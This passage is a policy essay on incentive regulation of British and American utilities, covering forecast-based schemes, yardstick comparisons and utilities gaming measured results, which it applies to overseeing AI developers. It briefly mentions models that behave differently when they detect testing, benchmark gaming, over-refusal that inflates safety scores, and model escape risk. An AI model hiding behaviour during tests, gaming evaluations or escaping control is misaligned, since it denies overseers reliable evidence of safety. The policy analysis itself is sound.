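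There was soon a dispute over whether companies had exaggerated their forecasts. In 2008 the consultancy Frontier Economics, working for the network owner CE Electric, pointed out that companies had spent 18% less than their investment budgets in the first two years. Companies with the highest forecasts accounted for much of the underspending. Shuttleworth replied that two years were too few to judge, since the companies would be back on budget if they overspent by 12% in the remaining three. He also tested whether cautious companies would forecast high as insurance, and found that even a very cautious company facing wide uncertainty would raise its forecast by only two or three percentage points.

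By 2018, Ofgem was more than halfway through three of its four price controls for energy networks, and it found that companies had systematically forecast higher costs than they now expected. It acknowledged that some of the difference could be real savings. But companies that lose so little by exaggerating can be expected to forecast high, and Ofgem began looking for a replacement.

### The British Gas appeal

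Before that, Ofgem had changed the terms of the 2015 scheme after companies submitted their forecasts. In 2013 it had said that a company that forecast and then spent the amount Ofgem estimated would just earn its cost of capital. Ofgem planned to base the estimate on the cheapest quarter of the 14 companies' plans.

After companies submitted their final plans, Ofgem made further deductions because it thought they had underestimated the savings from smart-grid technology and overestimated how fast their wages and other input prices would rise. These deductions left all ten companies whose prices were still undecided with forecasts above Ofgem's estimate. The other four had already settled on favourable terms. Ofgem wanted the best of the ten to receive a reward, so it raised the break-even score from 100 to 102.9 for all ten. This cut their combined upfront penalty from about £290 million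 to £3 million.

British Gas, which pays network charges as an electricity supplier, appealed to the CMA. It argued that Ofgem could not improve plans that companies had already submitted, and that companies would now expect lower penalties for inflated forecasts.

The CMA agreed that the change came too late to improve the current plans. But it found that Ofgem had led companies to expect rewards for being more efficient than their peers, and could reasonably worry about losing credibility if nobody received one. The CMA objected to the size of the change because, by Ofgem's own reasoning, about four of the 14 companies should have had scores good enough for a reward, but Ofgem had set the cut-off so that six did. The CMA tightened the cut-off, which reduced the companies' allowed revenue by about £105 million over eight years. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* puts this at less than 0.4%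 of their revenue. The CMA rejected British Gas's other four grounds of appeal.

Even the calculation of the cheapest quarter was open to dispute, because Microsoft Excel has two quartile functions. On the same scores, they gave cut-offs of 107.77 and 106.9. The CMA chose 107.77 because Ofgem normally used the function that produced it.

Changing the break-even score moves every company's reward by the same amount, so an accurate forecast still earns the most within the scheme. But companies may start to forecast with future changes in mind. A regulator can reduce this risk by deciding how it will calculate its estimate, including any late deductions, before it asks for forecasts.

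In 2018 Ofgem considered three replacements for the IQI. One was a simpler version with a stronger reward for accuracy. Another was Ofwat's scheme, under which a water company that forecasts 10% above the baseline keeps 40% of any underspend but bears 60% of any overspend. The third was a *blended sharing factor*, which depends on how much of a company's spending the regulator can estimate for itself. In Ofgem's example, a company plans to spend £1,000 million, and Ofgem can set an independent baseline for £600 million of it. The sharing rate is 50% for that part and 0% for the rest, so the company keeps 30% of any saving overall.

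Ofgem chose the blended factor for the price controls that began in 2021, along with separate rewards and penalties for the quality of companies' plans. A company's incentive to save is now strongest where the regulator relies least on the company's forecast. The drawback is a weaker incentive to save on unusual projects, where the company knows most.

### Yardstick competition

A regulator can rely less on forecasts if it has several similar firms to compare. The best-known proposal, summarised by Joskow, is Andrei Shleifer's *yardstick competition* (1985), in which the regulator sets each firm's price according to the costs of the others.

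Suppose four companies serve similar towns, and each spends £100 million and receives the average cost of the other three. If one company cuts its costs to £80 million, it still receives £100 million and keeps the £20 million difference. The other three now receive only £93.3 million each, so they have to find savings too. Once all four spend £80 million, each receives £80 million and none makes an excess profit. No company has a reason to hide a saving, because its own costs don't affect how much it receives.

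Companies can defeat the scheme by agreeing not to cut costs. The scheme also depends on the companies being alike, which they seldom are. Regulators therefore use statistics to adjust for differences such as customer density, but they can adjust only for what they can measure. If they leave out terrain, a company serving a hilly area looks inefficient, and one serving a flat area earns extra profit because its land is flat.

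Each merger also leaves fewer firms to compare. According to Jamasb and colleagues, Ofgem estimated that the information lost in a merger between two electricity distributors was worth £32 million, and it reduced the merged companies' revenue by that amount over five years.

### Gaming a comparison

Jamasb and colleagues simulated how companies could profit from manipulating such comparisons. They used data for the year 2000 on 28 electricity distributors in the north-eastern United States, and treated five of them as if they were under one regulator. Because the manipulation was simulated, the results show how much companies could gain from it but not how common it was.

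The researchers used *data envelopment analysis*, a method that several European regulators have used, to compare companies' operating costs with the amount of electricity they delivered, their number of customers and the length of their networks. The companies that deliver the most for their money get a score of 100%. A company with a score of 60% should, according to the method, be able to do the same work for 60% of its current cost. The imaginary regulator gave each company five years to close the gap but capped these savings at 8% a year. It also expected every company to become 1% more efficient each year.

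| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Firm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without gaming | 57.6% | 38.1% | 100% | 100% | 67.6% |
| Score if the firm adds 10% to its own costs | 52.4% | 34.7% | 100% | 100% | 61.4% |
| Change in the firm's five-year allowance | +10.2% | +10.1% | +10.0% | +10.0% | +8.7% |
| Score with fixed weights on outputs | 42.5% | 26% | 87.4% | 100% | 59.5% |
| Change in the firm's five-year allowance | +0.6% | +0.5% | −7.5% | 0% | −1.1% |
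| Score if Firms 3 and 5 merge | 67.3% | 42.7% | 91.5% (merged) | 100% | 91.5% (merged) |

In the first simulation, a company could gain by inflating its costs just before the review, even if this made it look less efficient, because the regulator started from its reported costs and then asked for gradual savings. When Firm 5 added 5% to its costs, its efficiency score fell from 67.6% to 64.3%, but its allowance over the next five years rose by 3.6%, or about $20 per customer. Firms 3 and 4 added 10% and kept their perfect scores. Firms 1 and 2 were already so inefficient that the 8% limit protected them from tougher targets.

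Companies can also lobby over how the regulator measures output. The researchers tried weights like those Ofgem had used, with half the weight on customer numbers and a quarter each on electricity delivered and network length. Firm 3 no longer had a perfect score and its allowance fell by 7.5%, while Firms 1 and 2 gained slightly. These conflicting interests make it harder for the companies to lobby together, but each still has a reason to argue for the measure that favors it.

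The merger of Firm 3, which had a perfect score, and Firm 5, which had 67.6%, produced the oddest result. If their costs simply added up, the merged company should have scored about 78%. It scored 91.5% because Firm 3 had helped set the standard and was no longer a separate company to compare against. The merged company's allowance was 10.1% higher than the two separate allowances combined, or about $50 more per customer, even though the merger produced no real savings. Firms 1 and 2 also looked more efficient, although nothing about them had changed.

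Comparing companies makes a regulator less dependent on each company's forecast, but the regulator still depends on the companies' accounts. Jamasb and colleagues recommend checking whether a company's costs rise in review years and averaging the results of several methods, so that a company gains less by manipulating any one of them. They also conclude that comparing companies takes more reliable data than regulators first expected.

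### A menu for AI developers

An overseer of AI developers could offer faster release in exchange for deeper inspection. Suppose the ordinary review of a new model takes 40 days. A developer can shorten it to 10 days by opening its training records and internal test results to inspectors. If the inspectors find a serious problem, they may delay the release by another 100 days. Each day of earlier release is worth $2 million to the developer, and hosting the inspectors costs it $20 million in staff time.

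Suppose a careful developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the inspectors will find a serious problem, and a careless one thinks there is a 40% chance. For simplicity, assume the ordinary review would find nothing.

| | Careful developer ($m) | Careless developer ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing 30 days earlier | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of hosting inspectors | −20 | −20 |
| Expected cost of further delay | −10 | −80 |
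| Total | 30 | −40 |

The careful developer chooses inspection and the careless one stays with the ordinary review. The careful developer's $30 million gain resembles the flat water company's rent, and the overseer can reduce it. The careful developer would accept inspection for any time saving of more than 15 days.

However, under this menu the most worrying models end up in the least thorough review. When a utility chooses the weaker contract, the worst result is some waste, but here it could be the release of a dangerous model. The ordinary review therefore has to be strict enough for developers that have something to hide. An AI overseer has more freedom than a water regulator to be strict, because it can refuse a release altogether.

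The menu also assumes that developers know how risky their models are. A water company knows whether its pipes run uphill, but a developer may believe that an unsafe model is safe. An overconfident developer will choose inspection even if its model is unsafe, and other developers may avoid inspection because they fear leaks of trade secrets. The overseer should therefore treat the choice as weak evidence of safety and rely mainly on what the inspectors find.

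### Forecasts of rare harm

A version of the IQI for AI might ask developers to forecast the harm their models will cause and reward them for accuracy. The IQI worked as well as it did because Ofgem could compare each forecast with audited spending a few years later. A regulator could not check forecasts of catastrophes this way, because even a careless developer will probably go five years without a catastrophe.

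In theory, a large enough penalty after a catastrophe would still give a developer reason to forecast honestly. Suppose a developer can avoid $10 million a year in precautions by reporting an annual risk of 0.1% when it believes the risk is 1%. It expects to pay the penalty in one year out of 100, so the penalty for understating the risk must exceed $1 billion. For a risk of one in 10,000, the penalty must exceed $100 billion. Rarer harms therefore require larger penalties, which the developer is less likely to be able to pay.

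An overseer can ask for forecasts of more frequent events instead. Before a release, a developer might forecast how many of 200 attempts by outside testers to bypass its safeguards will succeed. The overseer would know the result within weeks and could reward accuracy much as Ofgem did. The forecast should not affect the pass mark, or the developer would again help to set its own baseline. An accurate forecast would show that the developer understands how its safeguards perform in such tests, but not that it can predict a catastrophe.

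### When a rule can keep out only the unsafe

A menu could also lead unsafe providers to stay out of the market voluntarily. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible. In its model, the regulator sees only how an AI system behaves on a sample of test cases, while the provider knows how it behaves in general. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences, each of which sets how much the provider can earn depending on the test results. Ideally, every provider that complies with the rule expects to earn more than the fee, and no other provider does.

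They proved that a menu can achieve this only if every random mixture of non-compliant behaviour also counts as non-compliant. If the rule meets this condition, and a technical one about borderline cases, a suitable menu exists.

Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests about biology and at least 90% of those about hacking. Model A refuses 98% of the biology requests and 86% of the hacking requests, while Model B refuses 86% and 98%. Both models fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 92% of each kind and passes.

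The regulator cannot design a licence that admits this mixture but keeps out both models. Half of the mixture's answers come from each model, so its expected earnings under any licence are the average of A's and B's. If the fee is $15 million and a licence would earn A $12 million and B $14 million, the mixture would earn $13 million and stay out, even though it complies. For the mixture to earn $15 million, at least one of the two models would have to earn that much, and it could then enter too.

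Overseers often use checklists, and a checklist that fails a model for missing any one item will usually have this flaw. Singh and colleagues suggest two remedies. The regulator can count all mixtures of failing models as failing, but this excludes some providers that met the original rule. It can instead set a limit on a weighted average of the results, but then a good score in biology can make up for a poor one in hacking. For dangerous requests, counting mixtures as failing seems better, because a person who keeps repeating a hacking request will soon reach the model that is worse at refusing it.

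Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that mixed three prohibited patterns of test results in equal parts. The provider got a profitable licence from a regulator that checked for each pattern separately, but not from one that also checked for mixtures. The researchers also trained image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds, using photographs in which 95% of the water birds appeared against water. A classifier that relied heavily on the background never earned back its entry fee of 15 units, while one trained to rely on it less reached the maximum licence value of 250.

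The experiments are small and use much simpler systems than frontier models. The theorem also assumes that providers know how their systems behave, care about expected profit, and don't affect one another's earnings. The last assumption is doubtful for frontier developers because they compete closely. An overseer can still use the result to check a proposed rule before adopting it. A rule that fails the check may still be useful, but it will let in some unsafe providers or keep out some safe ones.

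### Comparing a handful of developers

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a yardstick based on their average would depend heavily on each one. In a group of 14, each company contributes a thirteenth of the average against which another is judged, compared with a third in a group of four. If the most careful developer merged with another or left the market, the rest would immediately look better, as Firms 1 and 2 did in the simulation.

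Comparison is still useful for problems that all developers share. Suppose someone finds a new way past safeguards, and successful attacks double at every company in the same month. An overseer that looked at only one developer might blame its staff, but one that compared several would see that the problem affected the whole industry. It could then ask why one company fixed the weakness in three days and another took three weeks.

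A purely relative standard would be dangerous, however. In the British Gas case, the CMA accepted that Ofgem could reward the companies that were more efficient than their peers, even though all of them had fallen short of its final estimate. For electricity costs, the worst outcome is a somewhat higher bill. But if every AI developer has weak safeguards, even the best may be unsafe. An overseer should therefore set a minimum that every developer must meet and use comparisons only above it.

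A yardstick can also discourage developers from helping one another. If a developer finds a better safeguard and shares it, its rivals' results improve and its own look worse by comparison. Electricity companies have a similar reason not to share ways of cutting costs, but safety research does much more good when everyone uses it. An overseer that ranks developers would need to credit them separately for sharing their methods.

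### If a rival releases a model without safeguards

Some developers compare themselves with their rivals in a way that can lower standards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

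The argument for such a clause is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same help adds less danger than the first. A developer that holds back may also lose customers and influence to a careless one.

The strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm. It is strongest for misuse when the rival's model is free, equally capable and impossible to recall. It is weaker if the rival can repair its safeguards within a week, or if the second company has many more users. It fails for loss of control, because each model can escape independently. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double the chance with one model.

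The clause also reverses the logic of Shleifer's yardstick competition, in which a firm gains by doing better than the others. The clause lets the least careful developer loosen the standard for everyone else. If three developers have similar clauses, one release can trigger all of them. Even if each stays a little more protective than the careless developer, standards across the industry could fall a long way.

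Developers also judge for themselves whether the trigger has occurred, although they can see little of their rivals' internal safeguards. A company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to conclude that a competitor's precautions are inadequate. An overseer with access to both companies could judge this better. It could allow an exception only for the safeguard that the rival had made pointless, and end the exception once the rival had fixed the problem. It should allow no exception for precautions against loss of control.

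## Rewarding measured results

A price cap rewards a network for cutting costs even when the cuts lead to more power failures, so regulators also pay for results. Britain has done this for local electricity networks since 2002 through the Interruptions Incentive Scheme.

### Turning power cuts into money

According to Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026), the scheme uses two measures: the number of interruptions a year per 100 customers, and the average number of minutes each customer spends without power. Each company has its own target for both. Its yearly reward works like this:

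Reward = N × [r₁ × (T₁ − A₁)/100 + r₂ × (T₂ − A₂)]

N is the number of customers. T₁ and A₁ are the target and actual number of interruptions per 100 customers, and T₂ and A₂ are the target and actual minutes lost. The rates r₁ and r₂ are the amounts the company earns for each interruption and each minute it avoids. If the result is negative, the company pays a penalty.

Suppose a company has 2 million customers and targets of 50 interruptions per 100 customers and 35 minutes lost per customer, with rates of £15 per interruption and 40p per minute. This year it records 45 interruptions and 36 minutes. It earns £1.5 million for the 100,000 interruptions it avoided and loses £0.8 million for the 2 million extra customer-minutes, so its net reward is £0.7 million.

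Ofgem also limits how much a company can gain. In 2024/25 Northern Powergrid paid a penalty of £9.0 million, equal to 39% of its maximum reward, which implies a maximum of about £23 million. SP Energy Networks did best, earning a reward of £2.1 million, or 8% of its maximum.

### When only part of the work is measured

Power cuts are easy to count, but a network company also does work whose results take years to appear. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that if an employer strongly rewards one task and can't measure another, workers shift their effort to the rewarded task. The employer may then do better with a small bonus for that task, or none.

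Suppose the company in the example can speed up its repairs in two ways. It can hire another crew for £1 million, which would provide faster repairs worth £4 million to customers. Or it can move its inspectors on to repairs, which would provide faster repairs worth £10 million to customers now. But without inspections, old equipment will fail later, costing customers £15 million and the company £4 million. The regulator can measure repairs but not inspections, and pays the company a percentage of what faster repairs are worth to customers. The table shows the company's profit from each choice, with its best option in bold.

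| Company's choice | No reward (£m) | 40% reward (£m) | 80% reward (£m) | Effect on customers before they pay the reward (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hire a repair crew | −1 | **0.6** | 2.2 | +4 |
| Move the inspectors | −4 | 0 | **4** | −5 |

With no reward, the company changes nothing. With a 40% reward, it hires the crew, and customers gain £2.4 million after paying the reward. With an 80% reward, it drops its inspections, and customers lose £13 million, including the £8 million reward they pay the company.

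The argument holds only if the two tasks compete for the same people or money. If inspections also prevented faults next month, a reward for fewer power cuts would encourage inspections too, and the regulator could safely offer a larger reward. A regulator can also protect unmeasured work by requiring a minimum amount of it, or by giving it to a separate team that doesn't share in the reward.

British networks provide weak evidence of the problem. Ofgem pays nothing for three environmental results: carbon emissions, oil leaking from old cables, and leaks of SF₆, an insulating gas that strongly warms the climate. In 2024/25, 12 of the 14 networks missed at least one of these targets. The oil that National Grid's local networks used to top up leaking cables rose by 379% in a year. But companies also missed many targets with financial incentives, and better reporting explains part of the rise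 in one company's reported SF₆ leaks.

### Better scores without lying

A company can sometimes improve its score by changing how it classifies events. Ofgem leaves severe storms out of the interruption figures because companies can't prevent them. Suppose a storm cuts off 60,000 of the example company's customers for five hours. The company loses £8.1 million unless the storm qualifies as exceptional, in which case it loses nothing. This gives it a strong reason to argue that a borderline storm was exceptional. Companies first claim which events qualify, and Ofgem then assesses those claims.

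Complaint targets raise a similar difficulty. Ofgem penalises companies that miss its target for handling complaints, and in 2024/25 the network serving southern England met it easily. That network also recorded more complaints than any other and had the lowest customer satisfaction score. Its owner, SSEN, explained that it logs any concern as a complaint so that staff deal with it quickly. This may well be good service, but it would also improve the company's complaints score. If 30 of a company's 100 serious complaints are still open after a month, its failure rate is 30%. If it also logs 200 minor concerns and settles them the same day, the rate falls to 10%, although it handles serious complaints no better. Ofgem has noted that clearer rules on what counts as a complaint could make companies easier to compare.

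When a measure has several parts, a company can earn a reward by doing well on the easier ones. Ofgem's reward for helping vulnerable customers depends mostly on how many people a company signs up for priority services. All 14 networks earned it in 2024/25, even though seven missed their target for customer satisfaction with help switching to low-carbon technology. Some companies also earned money for customer satisfaction despite an overall score below target, because a good result in one part of the survey was enough.

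Companies set their own environmental and safety targets. Ofgem doesn't pay them for meeting these targets, so they have less reason to choose easy ones, but the public can't use the results to compare companies.

### High returns in the first RIIO controls

Britain's first RIIO price controls ran for eight years, from 2013 for electricity transmission and from 2015 for local distribution. Ofgem expected shareholders' returns to range from about 2.5% to 10.5% a year after inflation, with only the best companies near the top. By 2019 the companies were forecasting an average of 9.2%, according to *Electricity networks* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Ofgem estimated that companies on the London stock market returned 5.25% to 5.75% on average, and most of those were riskier businesses.

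| Source of return | Transmission | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline set by Ofgem | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Spending less than allowed | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Other measured performance | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Total | 9.3% | 9.1% |

For distribution companies, measured results were therefore worth more than twice as much as underspending. The companies expected £890 million from the interruptions scheme alone, before deducting the cost of the improvements. By 2020, power cuts were about half as frequent as when the scheme began, and their length had fallen by around 60%.

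But Ofgem had fixed the targets so far in advance that companies were already beating them when the new control started. Suppose the example company's target is 60 interruptions per 100 customers and it has already reached 50. At £15 per interruption, it earns £3 million a year, or £24 million over eight years, without improving any further. Ofgem had also raised the rewards for reducing interruptions, which made the easy targets more expensive.

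Ofgem had trouble setting harder targets because companies can appeal to the courts or the CMA. It needs strong evidence to defend a target there, and the companies hold most of that evidence. Ofgem also met transmission companies one at a time shortly before settling the first control, and heard their concerns about the baseline return. It later decided to hold these discussions with all interested parties together.

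Some of the underspending was luck, because inflation and demand for new connections were both lower than Ofgem had forecast. Companies also held money for projects that never went ahead. National Grid voluntarily gave up about £590 million of this money, and Western Power Distribution returned £77 million linked to cancelled railway electrification. Ofgem had no specific way to recover such money, and five of the six distribution companies made no voluntary contribution.

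### Efficiency or generous rules?

The consumer charity Citizens Advice had already attacked these returns in 2017. Its report *Energy networks making £7.5bn in unjustified profit over 8 years* covered gas as well as electricity and divided the £7.5 billion into three parts. Ofgem had overestimated investors' risk, which cost customers £3 billion, and had assumed interest rates that turned out too high, which cost £3.4 billion. The other £1.1 billion came from incentives that, in the charity's view, had rewarded companies for inflating their cost estimates. The total depends heavily on the assumptions, and the charity's *Energy Consumers’ Missing Billions* gives a range of £3.5 billion to £11.1 billion.

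The companies rejected the figures. In *Energy networks respond to Citizens Advice research on utility regulation*, David Smith, chief executive of the Energy Networks Association, called the calculations "simply wrong" and argued that they ignored the cost of preparing networks for renewable power and electric cars. He added that network costs had fallen by 17% since 1990 because the companies ran their networks more efficiently.

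That reply doesn't settle the dispute, because costs can fall over 25 years while the targets for the latest eight are still too easy. The National Audit Office later supported part of the criticism, concluding that Ofgem had given too little weight to recent evidence about investors' risk and that using this evidence could have saved electricity customers at least £800 million. Ofgem told the auditors that companies had become more efficient than anyone could have foreseen, but that the companies had probably also overstated some costs. Joskow doubts that efficiency was the main reason for the low spending on distribution. In his view, companies had budgeted for ambitious climate policies and then spent less when progress was slower than planned.

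In 2018 Ofgem considered making the rewards less generous halfway through the distribution control. It decided against this because investors might demand higher returns in future, although it had little evidence of how large that effect would be. Customers therefore kept paying for rewards based on targets that Ofgem knew were easy to meet.

### Harder targets and another windfall

For the second round, Ofgem went back to five-year controls and planned to cut the baseline return by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points. It also reduced the companies' share of any saving, which had been 45% to 70% across the first controls. Electricity transmission companies kept between 33% and 49% in the second round. Ofgem also wanted more targets that it could update during a control, and it added a limit on extreme returns.

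It also tried to lower every company's baseline return, because companies nearly always beat their targets. It first proposed a deduction of 0.5 percentage points and settled on about half that. *DD day*, by Horgan, Grimwood and Wangmo in the trade magazine Utility Week, reports that the CMA overturned the deduction.

The second control for local electricity networks began in April 2023. Citizens Advice's *Our views on the Ofgem RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations* predicted that companies would again find the incentive targets too easy. For power cuts, this was wrong in the first two years, when companies paid £50.9 million in net penalties even though they had fewer and shorter power cuts in the second year than in the first. But they still gained a net £57.4 million from all the incentives combined. The largest gain, £58.1 million, came from a newer reward for how well they manage local supply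 and demand.

Companies also complained. Utility Week reported that the incentives could add at most 2.65 percentage points to a company's return on equity but subtract up to 4. A director at UK Power Networks thought this leaned too far towards penalties. UK Power Networks then earned £43.7 million over the first two years, the largest reward of any group.

Even with harder targets, luck has mattered far more than performance for some companies. Inflation rose sharply from 2021, and the controls compensated companies as though their borrowing costs had risen with it. A company with £100 million of debt at a fixed 4% pays £4 million a year whatever happens to inflation. If its control allows 2% plus inflation, its allowance rises from £4 million to £12 million when inflation rises from 2% to 10%. Citizens Advice's *Debt to society* put the gain across all energy networks at about £4 billion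 since 2021.

National Grid's *Regulatory Financial Performance Reporting* (2025) gives a return of 7.56% for its local electricity networks in 2024/25. Of this, 5.59 percentage points came from the baseline, 1.95 from financing and 0.02 from operational performance, which all the targets and penalties were meant to influence. A designer should therefore test how a scheme would pay out if prices, interest rates or demand changed sharply, as well as how it rewards good and bad managers.

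The third round covers gas networks and electricity transmission from April 2026 to March 2031, under Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025). In its July 2025 draft, Ofgem proposed to stop protecting fixed-rate debt against inflation. It also proposed that electricity transmission companies, which are planning large projects with uncertain prices, bear or keep a much smaller share of any difference between their spending and their allowance. Their share would be 25% of the difference up to 5% of the allowance, 5% of the part between 5% and 15% of the allowance, and nothing beyond that. A company that had an allowance of £1,000 million and spent £1,200 million would bear £17.5 million of the excess. At the 33% rate that applied to National Grid in the second round, it would bear £66 million.

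Ofgem made this change because companies could not control the risks. Applying the new terms to all large projects had another advantage, because different sharing rates would have let companies profit by moving costs between categories.

### American performance-based regulation

American regulators use many of the same tools but avoid calling them incentives. A few told Joskow that "incentive regulation" sounded like a gift to utilities, while "performance-based regulation" sounded tough. He found only about a dozen states with comprehensive schemes in place or being developed. Many more states have added rewards or penalties for one or two results.

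John Rowe, who ran New England Electric System, proposed the first of these rewards, which was for helping customers save energy. He told Joskow in the late 1980s that "the rat needs to smell the cheese". Regulators also addressed utilities' conflict of interest over energy saving through *revenue decoupling*, which California began in 1982. The regulator adjusts prices so that a utility's income no longer depends on how much electricity it sells. If a utility needs $100 million to cover its fixed costs and sells 5% less than expected, it raises its charges slightly and still collects $100 million. About 30 states now have decoupling or something similar for at least one utility.

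Decoupling fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument well. A regulator that wants more of a task can pay more for it or weaken the reward for whatever competes with it. The second method doesn't require a precise measure of the task.

State regulators usually set targets from a utility's own past results or from those of similar companies. Using past results brings back the ratchet effect, while comparing companies requires adjusting for differences such as how many cables run underground. Results also vary from year to year by chance, so some states use a *deadband*, a range around the target within which the utility pays nothing. Others publish a scorecard with no money attached, though a regulator can still hold poor results against the utility at its next rate case.

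Massachusetts allows penalties of up to 2.5% of a utility's yearly revenue from its wires. For the company serving Boston, the maximum penalty came to more than 10% of net income. Massachusetts Electric paid about $13.7 million for missing some of its targets, when its net income was about $80 million.

Maine used multi-year plans with service targets for its largest utility from 1995 to 2013, then returned to traditional regulation because the expected benefits had not appeared. It tried again in 2023 with a two-year plan. Hawaii has had one of the most complete schemes since 2021, with rewards for several results, decoupling and shared profits. The commission that runs it has a permanent staff of only 68. Joskow considers the plan promising but difficult because it has so many components.

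### Why safety scores are easy to improve

Ofgem rewards power companies for fewer power cuts, and the companies can't choose which cuts to count. An overseer of AI developers might want to reward good scores on safety tests in a similar way, but a developer can often choose its tests, its settings, and which version of a model to test.

Meta did this in 2025 with a public leaderboard called Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Meta then advertised the second-place ranking of a version it had tuned for conversation. The model the public could download was different, and ranked far lower when the leaderboard's operators added it. Meta had labelled the high-scoring version experimental in its announcement,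 so it had not falsified anything.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each one's score by 10 points up or down (one standard deviation). The best score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that reports only this score misleads everyone about the model, even though the model did get that score. The remedy is to choose a version and then test it again on new questions or with new voters.

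A developer can also train a model towards a test. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the dangerous requests in a safety test, and the developer trains it on similar requests until it refuses 98%. It may still refuse only 80% of dangerous requests that are phrased differently, in which case the score has improved much more than safety has. The developer could also raise the score by making the model refuse anything that mentions chemistry, which would make it less useful to students and doctors without stopping an attacker who avoids the obvious words.

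AI test scores can also mislead in a way that utilities' results don't, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A good score can therefore overstate how safely the model behaves in ordinary use, even if the developer has been honest.

### Which AI results could earn a reward

A reward works best for results that an outsider can check and that a developer can improve only by doing something useful. Few measures of AI safety meet both conditions, and most that do concern how openly and quickly a developer acts rather than how safe its models are.

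| Result | How to game it without lying | Suitable for a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents on time | Class fewer events as incidents | Yes, if outsiders sample the developer's logs |
| Agreement with an independent rerun of a test | Choose an easy test | Yes, if the overseer chooses the test |
| Speed in fixing weaknesses that outsiders find | Block one attack and leave similar ones open | Yes, if the outsiders try variations |
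| Refusing dangerous requests | Refuse harmless requests too | Only together with a measure of harmless requests refused |
| High score on a public safety test | Train towards it or enter many versions | No |
| Few reported incidents | Look for fewer | No |
| Years without a catastrophe | Take risks and be lucky | No |

Prompt reporting needs a careful definition. Suppose two developers each have 50 incidents in a year. The first detects 45 and reports 40 of them on time. The second has poor monitoring, so it detects only 10 and reports all 10 on time. If the overseer rewards a low number of reported incidents, the second developer scores better. It also scores better if the overseer rewards the share of detected incidents reported on time, which is 100% for the second developer and 89% for the first. Only an outsider who samples the logs and estimates that each had about 50 incidents can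 see that the first reported about 80% of its incidents on time and the second about 20%.

The number of reported hazards is a poor measure of safety. After National Grid changed its safety training, staff on its local networks reported five times as many near misses and other hazards. Ofgem attributes the increase to the training and a new safety management system. A penalty for each report would have given the company a reason not to encourage reporting. An AI overseer should likewise not penalize a developer for the number of incidents it reports promptly, although the overseer may still have to act on what it learns from them.

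An overseer can more easily measure how closely a developer's results match those of an independent rerun. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards stopped 97% of 1,000 attempts to misuse a model. An outside evaluator tries 1,000 new attempts of the same kind, and the safeguards stop 94%. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of less than 2 percentage points, so the developer's test was probably too easy or its safeguards were fitted too closely to that test. The overseer could pay the full reward for differences of up to 2 points, as American regulators do with a deadband, and reduce it for larger differences.

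This rewards a developer for knowing how well its safeguards work, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. A developer that honestly reports stopping 70% of attacks earns as much as one that honestly reports 97%, and the overseer can separately forbid the release of a model that stops only 70%. But two tests can agree and both be wrong if the model recognises both as tests, or if neither includes the most dangerous kind of attack.

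Some of the most valuable safety work would earn nothing under any of these measures. A researcher may spend six months looking for a danger that nobody has thought of and find none. Holmström and Milgrom's argument is a reason to keep the rewards for measured results modest, so that a developer doesn't move this researcher to work that pays.

However, an overseer controls only a small part of what a developer can earn. Suppose a researcher can earn the developer $1 million by improving a product, $200,000 in rewards by speeding up repairs to its safeguards, or nothing by searching for unknown dangers. Removing the $200,000 reward would make the repairs less attractive and leave the search just as unprofitable. Product work would still earn $1 million, and the overseer can't decouple the developer's revenue from its sales as California did with its utilities. Weak rewards therefore keep measured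 safety work from drawing researchers away from unmeasured safety work, but they can't keep product work from drawing researchers away from both. An overseer that wants the search to happen will have to require it, for example by setting a minimum amount of staff time and computing power for open-ended testing before each release.

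## Finding false reports

Rewarding a firm for measured results works only if the figures are accurate, and the firm usually collects them itself. Regulators in California and England have published detailed accounts of utilities whose staff manipulated such figures for years.

### Southern California Edison, 1997–2003

In 1997 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) began rewarding Southern California Edison, an electricity company, for satisfied customers and safe workers. CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) describes the formula. An outside firm, Maritz Research, telephoned customers and asked them to score Edison from 1 to 5, or 5+ if they were delighted. Edison's target was for 64% of scores to be 5 or 5+, averaged over four kinds of service. There was no reward or penalty within three percentage points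 of the target. Each point beyond that range earned or cost Edison $2 million a year, up to $10 million. The safety target was 13 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, including minor ones that needed only first aid.

Maritz could call only the people whose numbers Edison supplied. Many of those numbers came from planners, who design new connections and deal with the customer until the job is done. A planner who expected a bad score could leave the number out, scramble its digits, or enter a toll-free number, which Maritz never called. Some swapped the last digits and typed "99" in the extension field to mark the change. Others entered their own number, a relative's, or one from a "5+ Customer List".

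Meter readers could avoid bad scores even more easily. Maritz surveyed only customers whom the meter reader had flagged by pressing a button on a hand-held device, so a meter reader who had annoyed a customer could just not press the button. Edison later conceded that it had no practical way to check.

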